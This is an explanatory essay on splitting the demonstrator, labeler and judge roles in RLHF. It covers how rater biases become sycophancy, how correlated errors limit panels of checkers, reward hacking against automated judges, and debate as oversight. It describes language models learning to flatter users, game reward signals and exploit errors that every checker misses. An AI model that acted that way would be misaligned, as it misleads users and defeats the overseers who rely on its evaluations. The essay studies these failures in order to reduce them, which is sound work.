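# Splitting the demonstrator, labeler and judge roles in human feedback training

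## The jobs people do in human feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. It follows a longer first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. That stage teaches the model to write fluently, but plenty of the text is false or abusive, and the model reproduces those patterns too. So AI companies pay people to write examples of good answers and to choose between the answers the model gives.

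The jobs people do in human feedback training include demonstrator, labeler and judge. One worker can do all of them, or a company can give each job to a different person and keep the workers from seeing one another's part. This second arrangement, called role separation, might make it harder for a model to win approval by exploiting human weaknesses, depending on what the jobs are and how they connect.

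### One prompt, start to finish

OpenAI published an unusually full account of the process for InstructGPT, a 2022 model it built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors and a separate dataset for each stage. Because the datasets were separate, following a single prompt through all the stages is a slight simplification.

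Suppose someone asks a model how long to take antibiotics to get rid of a cold, not realizing that antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds. That person is the prompt writer. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on a public test page. Contractors wrote the rest, mainly because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the older GPT-3 and the project needed some to get started. Contractors wrote about nine in ten of the prompts used for demonstrations, but only about one in five of those used for comparisons.

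Next, a demonstrator writes an ideal answer. In this case, it would explain that antibiotics won't help and suggest what might. OpenAI collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

The model then produces several answers, and a labeler compares them. For example, answer A might recommend a seven-day course and answer B might correct the mistake. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert says the main reason to collect comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He adds that the winner is only better than the alternatives shown. All of them may be wrong. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

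A judge should also check the labeler's work. Annotation companies often give this job to a "reviewer". OpenAI did much of its checking in advance by giving would-be labelers a screening test.

The comparisons then go into a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. Training adjusts it so that the gap between two scores predicts the labelers' choice:

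P(labelers prefer B to A) = σ(*r(x, B)* − *r(x, A)*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that labelers will split evenly between them. If answer B scores one point higher, it predicts that B will win about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that imitated the demonstrators. No person rates answers in this stage. The language model trains against a prediction of what labelers would have chosen, and those choices were already a stand-in for answer quality. John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT and PPO papers, calls RLHF "a chain of approximations", each of which can widen the gap between the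 result and the goal (Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*).

### What it means to exploit a rater

Now suppose the labeler also believes that antibiotics cure colds, or is in a hurry, or simply finds a confident dosing schedule more helpful than a correction. She picks A. Exploiting a human, in the sense that matters here, means just this: the model earns reward for an answer that a rater wrongly approves. It takes no intention on the model's part. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* recalls an older worry that human feedback could produce systems that "exploit flaws in human ratings", and reports that people do sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a truthful one. (Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user where correction is called for.)

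Training can't exploit many of the mistakes raters make. If labelers make random errors, those errors mostly cancel out and the reward model's scores become slightly noisier. Training can exploit a mistake only if it correlates with something the model can produce at will, such as length, a confident tone or agreement.

The model is usually trained against a reward model that pools many people's choices, so whether it learns to exploit a weakness in labelers depends on how common and how strong that weakness is. Suppose labelers compare a flattering wrong answer with a correct one, and a tenth of them always choose the flattering answer while the rest choose it 30% of the time. The flattering answer wins 37% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it below the correct one. If six labelers in ten always choose it, it wins 72%, and training pushes the model toward it. With these made-up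 numbers, the flattering answer starts winning most comparisons when about 29% of labelers always choose it, so a strong weakness in a minority of labelers can be enough. Pooling also doesn't help much when the flattering answer is just as correct as the other one. If a tenth of labelers always choose the flattering answer and the rest split evenly, it wins 55% of comparisons, and a good reward model will pick up that small edge.

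Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of labelers they were not trained on. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The reward models were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers whose choices had gone into the training. So habits peculiar to the training labelers accounted for less than three percentage points, and most of what the reward models had learned was shared taste. This is reassuring about one labeler's quirks, but less so about blind spots that most labelers have, because a reward model learns those together with the taste. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points to one source of these blind spots, working conditions that push many raters the same way at once, which an agreement check would miss.

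A model can also be rewarded for exploiting a rater's weakness if it has some clue about who is rating. The reward model sees the prompt as well as the answer, and when the prompt writer is also the rater, the prompt contains many hints about what the rater believes. Each rater might hold a different misconception, with none common in the pool, and the reward model could still learn to favor answers that go along with whatever the prompt assumes, which would please all of them.

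### Different people, withheld information, different incentives

"Separating the roles" can refer to any of three arrangements, and a company can easily have one without the others.

The obvious way to separate the jobs is to give them to different people. Most of the customers who wrote InstructGPT's prompts took no part in ranking the answers. But the demonstrators and labelers came from the same team of contractors and asked their questions in the same chat room, so OpenAI separated those two jobs much less.

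Another is to withhold information, for instance by not showing the judge the labeler's verdict. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users push back, one expert labeled 320 chatbot responses. A second expert labeled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or those of an automated judge (an AI model that scores answers in place of a person). The two experts agreed 77.5% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was a middling 0.58. If the second expert had seen the first one's labels, high agreement might have reflected only a reluctance to contradict a colleague. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when chatbots should apply a user's stored preferences, used three annotators per item, did not show them its authors' labels, and kept only the items on which all three agreed.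 This filter gives clean labels but discards the cases on which reasonable people differ.

The last is to give people different incentives. A ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-up button is rating an answer for their own purposes, and may click because it was pleasant to read. A paid labeler has guidelines to follow and a job to keep. Neither is obviously in a better position to give an honest rating. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert's open questions include whether labels from the workplace carry over to ordinary users and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Instructions alone can greatly change the standard labelers apply. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

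A reviewer who can see the labeler's choice and earns by the item is a different person, and has very little reason to disagree.

### Should the person who asks also rate?

In his textbook, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers to it, given the risk of sycophancy, a question he credits to Schulman. Schulman, quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), calls the choice "important and understudied". He thinks sycophancy probably results when one person does both jobs, "especially when the user does both".

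Lambert quoted this after an embarrassing week for OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which meant that the person who wrote the prompt also rated the answer. The episode fits Schulman's guess but doesn't really test it. OpenAI singled out user feedback, which it said can favor more agreeable answers and had likely amplified the shift. But it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and thought that each may have played a part. Users also differ from paid labelers in training and incentives, so even if the clicks were to blame, it would be hard to say which difference caused the problem.

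A rater might favor agreement for at least two reasons, and separating the roles affects them differently. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) distinguish self-agreement, where raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, from a preference for answers that support the user even when the rater doesn't share the user's belief. They conjecture that author-coupled labeling, in which the prompt writer also rates the answers, makes models more sycophantic, because a separate labeler is less likely to share the writer's mistake. A separate labeler can still defer to the user. Both preferences may also be less general than is usually assumed, since *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a mixed signal in three preference datasets.

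Separating the roles also has drawbacks, including delays in long conversations. Some projects have a labeler choose an answer at every turn, and the conversation normally continues from that answer. If the prompt writer isn't allowed to choose, they have to wait for someone else to do it before writing the next message. Lambert considers this "not really practical".

The other drawback is that an outsider has to guess what the prompt writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to infer the intent as best they could and to skip prompts that were too unclear, and they acknowledged that the guess might be wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of guess in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then asked six strangers to label each post. The strangers' majority label matched the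 posters' own labels poorly, with kappas between 0 and 0.45 depending on the emotion. Strangers who shared the poster's age group, gender and race did slightly better. Labeling the emotion in a post is a different task from rating an answer, so this is only an analogy. But *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that chatbot prompts tailored to one user are also harder for outsiders to check, partly because the annotator may not share that user's preferences.

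### What a label is supposed to be

How much these drawbacks matter depends on why a labeler's opinion should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three answers, which it calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension view, labelers stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. The right label is whatever the designers would have chosen, and they can always overrule a labeler. Coyne places InstructGPT under this view. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Independence among labelers matters little, because two labelers who confer can still arrive at what the designers think. The natural check is to compare their labels with the designers' own.

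On the evidence view, a label gives the designers new information, either about a fact or about what some community thinks. Coyne's example is Anthropic's early work on RLHF, in which the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping for some wisdom of the crowd. For matters of fact, the classic argument for such wisdom is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each labeler is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. If all eleven make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so the other ten labelers add no accuracy.

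Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest result, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Role separation has the most to offer on this view, because a judge who has seen the labeler's verdict, or who shares the labeler's misconception, adds less evidence than an independent judge would.

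On the authority view, a label counts because of who gave it. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. He thinks developers should seek binding input from the public on that question. The labelers then act like a small legislature, and disagreement among them is not a sign of error. Jury theorems don't apply because they assume that one option is objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems*. Labelers still need to be independent of the designers, because a company that picks them for agreeing with it undercuts their authority.

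Coyne grounds this authority in a random or representative pool, and denies that a single annotator has it just by being an annotator. But his idea can be extended to users, whose position is somewhat different from that of hired annotators. If someone asks for help with a letter to their sister, and the question is which draft comes closer to what they wanted to write, a stranger can't provide a less biased substitute for their verdict, because the stranger would be answering a different question. For judgments of this kind, the user's own verdict may be irreplaceable, and removing it to prevent sycophancy would remove what is worth measuring.

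The user with the cold has no such authority on whether antibiotics work. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to the view that suits it, which would let a prompt writer rate tone and fit while somebody else rates accuracy. In ordinary comparisons, annotators make a single choice, and the reward model, as Lambert notes, compresses honesty, tone, length and the annotator's own psychology into one number. If a user picks the response recommending a seven-day course both because it was kindly worded and because they already believed in antibiotics, the data record the choice but not the reasons for it.

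## What theory says separate roles can and cannot remove

A labeler may pick the seven-day course of antibiotics because they think it is correct or only because they want to spare the user a correction, but the choice affects training the same way. How much it helps to have a stranger do the labeling depends on how bias in labelers' choices becomes bias in the model. Shapira and colleagues trace this mathematically from the choices to the reward model, and then to the trained language model.

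### From labelers' choices to the model's answers

The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two reward scores into a predicted probability that labelers prefer one answer to the other. The same formula also gives the gap from the probability. If labelers prefer answer B to answer A with probability *p*, a reward model that fits their choices exactly scores B higher by the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A 60% win rate gives a gap of 0.41, and an 80% win rate gives 1.39.

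For the other half of the process, Shapira and colleagues assume that training finds the best possible trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. PPO only approximates this, but the ideal trade-off has an exact solution:

π_trained(*y* | *x*) = π_start(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*).

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a weight that grows with its reward. *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β is the optimization strength, which is high when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is low.

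Now let *A* equal 1 when an answer agrees with a false belief expressed in the prompt, and 0 when it corrects the belief. Their first theorem gives the effect of training on the rate of agreement:

change in agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's own answers. Training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when the agreeing answers it already gives tend to carry more weight than the correcting ones. In this picture training invents nothing and only changes the mix. If the starting model corrects a certain misconception almost every time, there is hardly any agreement to amplify, and even a badly biased reward does little at moderate strength.

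When β is small, the condition reduces to a comparison of averages, and agreement rises if the agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. The rule can fail under stronger optimization. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth earns 5. If agreement starts at 30%, training at β = 0.2 raises it to 31%, but training at β = 1 lowers it to 7%, because the corrections that earn 5 then make up most of the model's answers.

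Shapira and colleagues calculate the gap from labelers' votes. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they convert the probability that labelers prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average over the pairings. They use this average, *B*, as their measure of labeler bias. It measures how much labelers favor answers that agree with the user, whatever the user thinks, so it can be positive for prompts on both sides of the same dispute.

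If labelers' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the mean reward gap is positive if and only if *B* is positive (Theorem 4). In fact the proof shows that the two are equal. Real preferences seldom fit exactly, so Theorem 5 allows for error. If the reward model's predicted win rates are off by ε on average, and all the win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

mean reward gap ≥ *B* − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

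With an average error of two percentage points and win rates between 10% and 90%, the allowance is 0.22. If labelers choose agreement 60% of the time in every pairing, *B* is 0.41, which guarantees a positive gap. At 54%, *B* is 0.16, which is too small to guarantee one. Theorem 5 is the more relevant of the two for role separation because a pool of strangers mixes people who share the user's belief with people who don't, and the mixture generally won't fit the Bradley-Terry model even if each group does.

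Shapira and colleagues prove that a simple count of wins can also mislead. To illustrate their construction, suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is fawning and wins only 2%. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its mean reward is slightly lower than that of correction, because log-odds penalize lopsided losses heavily. This lower mean reward gives very little protection against agreement. At β = 1 the exact formula still raises agreement from 30% to 37%, since training drops the fawning answers and keeps the tactful ones. Labelers who object only to crude flattery therefore end up training the model to flatter more tactfully.

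Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from a public sycophancy test. Some prompts hinted that the user believed a wrong answer. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. The researchers generated 64 answers per prompt that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with hints, and the largest reward model, with about 7 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 0.4 billion.

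A different language model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward was kept. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often where the gap favored agreement and less often where it favored correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO than before.

These experiments are good evidence that a reward gap predicts which way the model will drift. They are weaker evidence about how common the gap is, because Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to get the two sets of answers, one stressing support for the user and the other accuracy. Some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. They also did not vary who did the labeling, so the experiments do not show where the gap comes from.

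### Self-agreement and deference

Shapira and colleagues say their conjecture about author-coupled labeling holds only if self-agreement accounts for a significant part of labelers' bias. A prompt writer who sincerely states a false belief holds it, whereas an independent labeler shares it only as often as it occurs in the labeler pool. But if the bias is mostly deference, in which raters side with the user without sharing the belief, replacing one rater with another changes little.

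An invented example shows how much that condition matters. Suppose a rater who holds the prompt's false belief picks the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and a rater who doesn't hold it picks that answer 35% of the time. If the prompt's author labels, agreement wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward gap in favor of agreement is ln(0.80/0.20) = +1.39. If strangers label and 20% of them share the belief, agreement wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 35% = 44%, and the gap is −0.24. If deference leads the strangers who don't share the belief to pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time instead, agreement wins 60%, and the gap is +0.41.

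| Who labels (invented numbers) | Agreement wins | Reward gap | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt's author | 80% | +1.39 | 63% | 96% |
| Strangers, 20% share the belief | 44% | −0.24 | 25% | 17% |
| Strangers, 80% share the belief | 71% | +0.90 | 51% | 86% |
| Strangers, 20% share the belief, the rest defer | 60% | +0.41 | 39% | 59% |

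Separating the roles works best on mistakes that few labelers share. With these numbers and no deference, strangers favor correction as long as fewer than a third of them hold the mistaken belief. Separation also works on disputed opinions. If the labeler pool splits evenly on a question and everyone picks their own side 80% of the time, strangers vote for the agreeing response half the time, while authors still vote for it 80% of the time. Separation does much less for popular misconceptions, as the third row shows, and the belief that antibiotics cure colds may well be one.

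Deference creates a minimum gap that no choice of strangers can reduce. Even if none of them shared the belief, a 55% win rate would leave a gap of +0.20. In the last row, separating the roles still removes about 70% of the original gap, a large improvement at any given optimization strength. But the remaining gap is still in the wrong direction, so a company that optimizes about 3.4 times as hard ends up with the same rate of agreement that author labeling would have produced.

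Deference needs a different remedy, because it depends on the labeler knowing what the user believes. A company could show labelers the question without the user's opinion, so they would have nothing to defer to. This is at least feasible for factual questions, since the sycophancy test that Shapira and colleagues used already pairs each leading question with a neutral version. But labelers who didn't know the user needed correcting couldn't judge whether a correction was tactful. And for many requests, such as feedback on a business plan, the user's opinion can't be removed from the prompt.

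Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward rather than changing the labelers, by subtracting a penalty from any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the simplified example, it equals the reward gap: 1.39 when authors label, 0.41 when strangers defer, and zero when strangers already favor correction. The two methods could therefore be combined, with role separation reducing the penalty needed. However, the penalty requires a program that can recognize agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Language models can learn to exploit the program's mistakes just as they exploit a rater's. The proposal is so far theoretical, and they leave its practical benefits to future work.

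### What a pool of labelers has in common

Sycophancy is one case of a more general problem. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model each annotator as having a personal bias toward some attribute of an answer, such as its length or formatting. They split that bias into the average across annotators and the individual's deviation from it. A language model receives the prompt but not the annotator's identity, so it can learn the average bias, by producing more of the attribute for everyone, but it cannot reproduce the individual deviations.

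The votes show only how annotators' biases differ from one another. If every annotator's bias toward an attribute rises by the same amount and the attribute's true value falls to match, the predicted votes don't change. A company can therefore compare its labelers to find one who is unusually fond of bullet points, but it can't tell from the votes whether bullet points make answers better or the whole pool overrates them.

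Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias of this kind to test how training changes it. They ended each answer in an existing dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favored one kind of signature by about 1.0 in log-odds, enough for it to win 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Individual annotators varied widely. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The share of the model's answers with the favored kind of signature rose from half to 96%. In the formula from the previous pages, a gap of 1 produces this shift at an optimization strength of about 3.2. Their method for correcting the bias removed 81–95% of the shift, but it works only if somebody names the attribute beforehand. By default it aims to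 keep the attribute as common as it was in the starting model's answers, though a company can set a different target.

The part of the result showing that a model can't absorb individual raters' quirks assumes that the model has no information about who is rating. Author-coupled labeling undermines that assumption because the prompt's author is also the rater, so the prompt contains hints about the rater. When a randomly assigned stranger does the rating, the prompt may still reveal a lot about its author but little about the rater. Role separation is most effective here because rater weaknesses that the model could have predicted from the prompt become noise.

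Independent labelers can still all be wrong in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a hypothetical case in which stressful working conditions affect 20% of labels and make a soothing answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels. This raises the answer's overall win rate by three points, for example from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap by 0.12. At an optimization strength of 10, that increase multiplies the odds of the soothing answer by 3.3. The labelers in this calculation never influence one another, and hiring ten times as many would measure the three-point shift more precisely but not remove it.

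### Adding more checkers

Many annotation projects have several people check the same work, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three people check each answer, and each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2³ = 0.8% of errors. Suppose instead that 10% of errors are ones that no checker can catch, perhaps because they repeat something almost everyone believes. To keep the average miss rate at 20%, each checker must miss 11.1% of the other errors. All three then miss 10% + 90% × 0.111³, or about 10.1%. That is nearly thirteen times as many errors, though each checker is as accurate as before. With seven more checkers, the share of errors that everyone misses would fall only to 10.0%.

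These figures also assume that a single objection is enough to reject an answer, but preference training usually pools votes. A majority of three independent checkers misses 10.4% of errors, so majority voting loses much of the benefit of independence even without a shared blind spot. With the blind spot, the majority misses 13.1%. Giving every checker a veto rejects more good answers: if each wrongly objects to 5% of them, the three together reject 14%.

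People who never meet can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the finished programs decides each output. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount the classic 1986 test, in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-interception program from the same specification without talking to each other. Across a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

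Eckhardt and Lee had already explained why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others or ambiguously specified, and programmers with similar training tend to misread them in similar ways. If *q* is the probability that a random programmer fails on a particular input, two programmers both fail on it with probability *q*². Across all inputs, the average of *q*² exceeds the square of the average *q* by the variance of *q*. In the example with the blind spot, 11.1% of errors get past any two checkers, instead of 4%, even though neither checker influences the other.

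This limits what a company gains by hiding the labeler's verdict from the judge. Suppose the blind spot is the same, but the judge can see the verdict and adopts it half the time. Then 15.6% of errors get past both the labeler and the judge. Hiding the verdict lowers that to 11.1%. This is a real gain from a simple measure, but most of the distance to 4% remains, because it comes from the errors themselves rather than from contact between the raters.

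Redundancy can help even when errors are shared. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

A standard way to summarize the loss is the effective number of raters. If *n* raters' errors have an average correlation of *r* with each other, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as averaging

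*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent raters would.

| Correlation *r* | 3 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | Limit, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Asking the same rater again is about the least useful way to add ratings. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings per item from the AI model with the most consistent errors were equivalent to 1.12 independent ratings, and no number of further ratings could have raised that above 1.13. Using different AI models helps, but less than the number of models suggests. Nine automated judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), and ten were equivalent to 3.51 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

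The formula suggests that the number of separate workplaces human labelers come from matters more than the number of labelers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers 1,000 raters in five groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups. Each group is equivalent to fewer than ten independent raters, and the whole workforce to about 48. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured this correlation for RLHF labelers.

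The effective number measures how noisy an average is, but a company worried about exploitation needs to know how often every checker misses the same error. Average correlation can't determine that. The three checkers with the blind spot have a correlation of 0.44 and an effective number of 1.6. But with the same miss rates and pairwise correlation, the share of errors that all three miss could be as low as 2.2% or as high as 11.1%, depending on how their misses overlap. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves the general version of this result. Chen also points out that a vote can't choose an answer nobody gave, so the rate at which all members of a panel are wrong together limits the accuracy of any vote among them.

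### Training selects for what every checker misses

Knight and Leveson tested their programs on random inputs, but once a language model is trained against its checkers' verdicts, its errors are no longer random with respect to those checkers.

Suppose a model makes 200 errors in every 1,000 answers. As before, 10% of them are invisible, so there are 180 ordinary errors and 20 that no checker can see. Before training, three checkers together miss 10.1% of the errors, and a company that audits them then can truthfully report that they catch about nine in ten. If training eliminates 95% of the ordinary errors and none of the invisible ones, 9 ordinary and 20 invisible errors remain, and the same three checkers miss 69% of them. The panel isn't useless, since the model now makes 29 errors instead of 200, but the 90% figure no longer describes the protection the panel gives.

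This is the mild case, in which raters like an invisible error exactly as much as a correct answer. They may like it more, for example if the wrong answer is simpler or more flattering. If invisible errors beat correct answers in 60% of comparisons, training makes them more common without any checker noticing. If we ignore the few ordinary errors, the share of answers with invisible errors rises from about 2% to 8% at β = 3, and to 59% at β = 10, where the model is wrong more often than right.

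Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze this kind of selection for panels of automated judges. They treat each judge's score as true quality plus an error. Averaging the scores of *n* judges divides the variance of their individual errors by *n*, and leaves the error they share as it was. A model then produces *K* candidate answers, and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. Leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt, the expected amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality is at most

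√(2*v* ln *K*),

where *v* is, roughly, the variance of the panel's averaged error. Take eight judges, each with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The limit is 0.88 with two candidates and 1.97 with 32. An infinite panel would lower the second figure only to 1.86. If the errors were independent, eight judges would already bring it to 0.93, and a larger panel could push it as close to zero as anyone liked.

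This is an upper bound, so the actual value may be lower, and it holds only if the judges' errors are well behaved even after the model has seen earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab warn that the guarantee doesn't cover training in which this condition fails as the model adapts. In their own test, panels of five judges picked a correct solution to grade-school math problems 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. The test was hard for any panel because the small model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right.

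Disagreement among raters reveals errors peculiar to individual raters, which averaging already handles, but not the errors they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal shared error, because if some amount is added to an answer's true quality and subtracted from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. Ferrara and colleagues' result about votes has the same structure. If a panel becomes more unanimous during training, the model may be improving, or it may be producing more answers that the judges all misjudge in the same way.

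Experiments with automated judges and reward models fit this account. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained language models against groups of reward models. The groups did better than single reward models, and did best when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Some exploits still worked because every member made similar errors. If people are at all like reward models in this respect, labelers with different backgrounds should make a better panel than labelers who differ only in which training session they attended.

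In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on math problems against several AI evaluators became more accurate at first. Later, its reward kept climbing while its accuracy fell, much as it did with a single evaluator. Adding evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse in accuracy.

To find out how well its separated roles work, a company has to test them on answers from the trained model and against something other than their own agreement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends checking whether exploits that fool one evaluator also fool others, and whether the quality of the work has improved. An answer key or automatic tests can supply an outside standard for math or code, but there may be no such standard for open-ended requests. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges from different model families that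 they had kept out of their panels for this purpose. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to put the answers in opposite orders.

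## How debate and recursive oversight divide the work

An outside standard is hardest to find for long, difficult work. A labeler who can't follow a 40-page proof or a large program will tend to judge it by whether it looks right, and so will a second rater working independently. Debate and recursive oversight give the rater AI help. AI systems argue about an answer or split it into parts, and a person then decides a question small enough for them to judge.

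### Two debaters and a judge

In debate, two AI systems argue and a weaker judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the question, answers and statements, and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

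The debates are only for training, and afterward the model can state its answer without one. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most of the debates. Debate therefore keeps the reward model of ordinary RLHF but has it score an argument between two systems instead of a single answer.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after each of these statements and be wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Each debate follows a single line of argument, so this one never covers the beaches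 or the price of flights. A debater that abandons its line, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses.

Checking a single line can be enough because the opponent chooses which line the judge checks. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but can add and can test whether one number is prime. The debater also has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half again, and after about 30 rounds the dispute is down to one number, which the judge tests.

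Irving and colleagues generalize this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can only make quick checks can normally settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

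The honest debater should have the advantage because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues base their whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds.

Irving and colleagues ran a small debate experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels chosen by the debaters. Its errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in debate mostly persuaded it that some other digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened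 because their rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater couldn't show the dark spot that would rule out an 8. Debate removed most of the scattered errors but left the ones that the honest debater had no way to rebut.

### What the judge has to accept

Suppose the question is whether antibiotics will cure a cold, and the judge already believes they will. The dishonest debater only has to agree, while the honest one has to argue from something the judge accepts, perhaps that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics attack parts of bacteria that viruses don't have. If the judge rejects those premises too, the honest debater loses, even though both debaters know its answer is right.

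Irving and colleagues connect this worry to belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Their complexity result suggests that the judge's limits stop mattering above some threshold of competence, but they leave open whether people are above it. Their possible remedies include better instructions, practice, giving more weight to better judges, and taking a majority vote among randomly chosen judges, though a vote can't correct a belief that most of the judges share.

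### Splitting up the question

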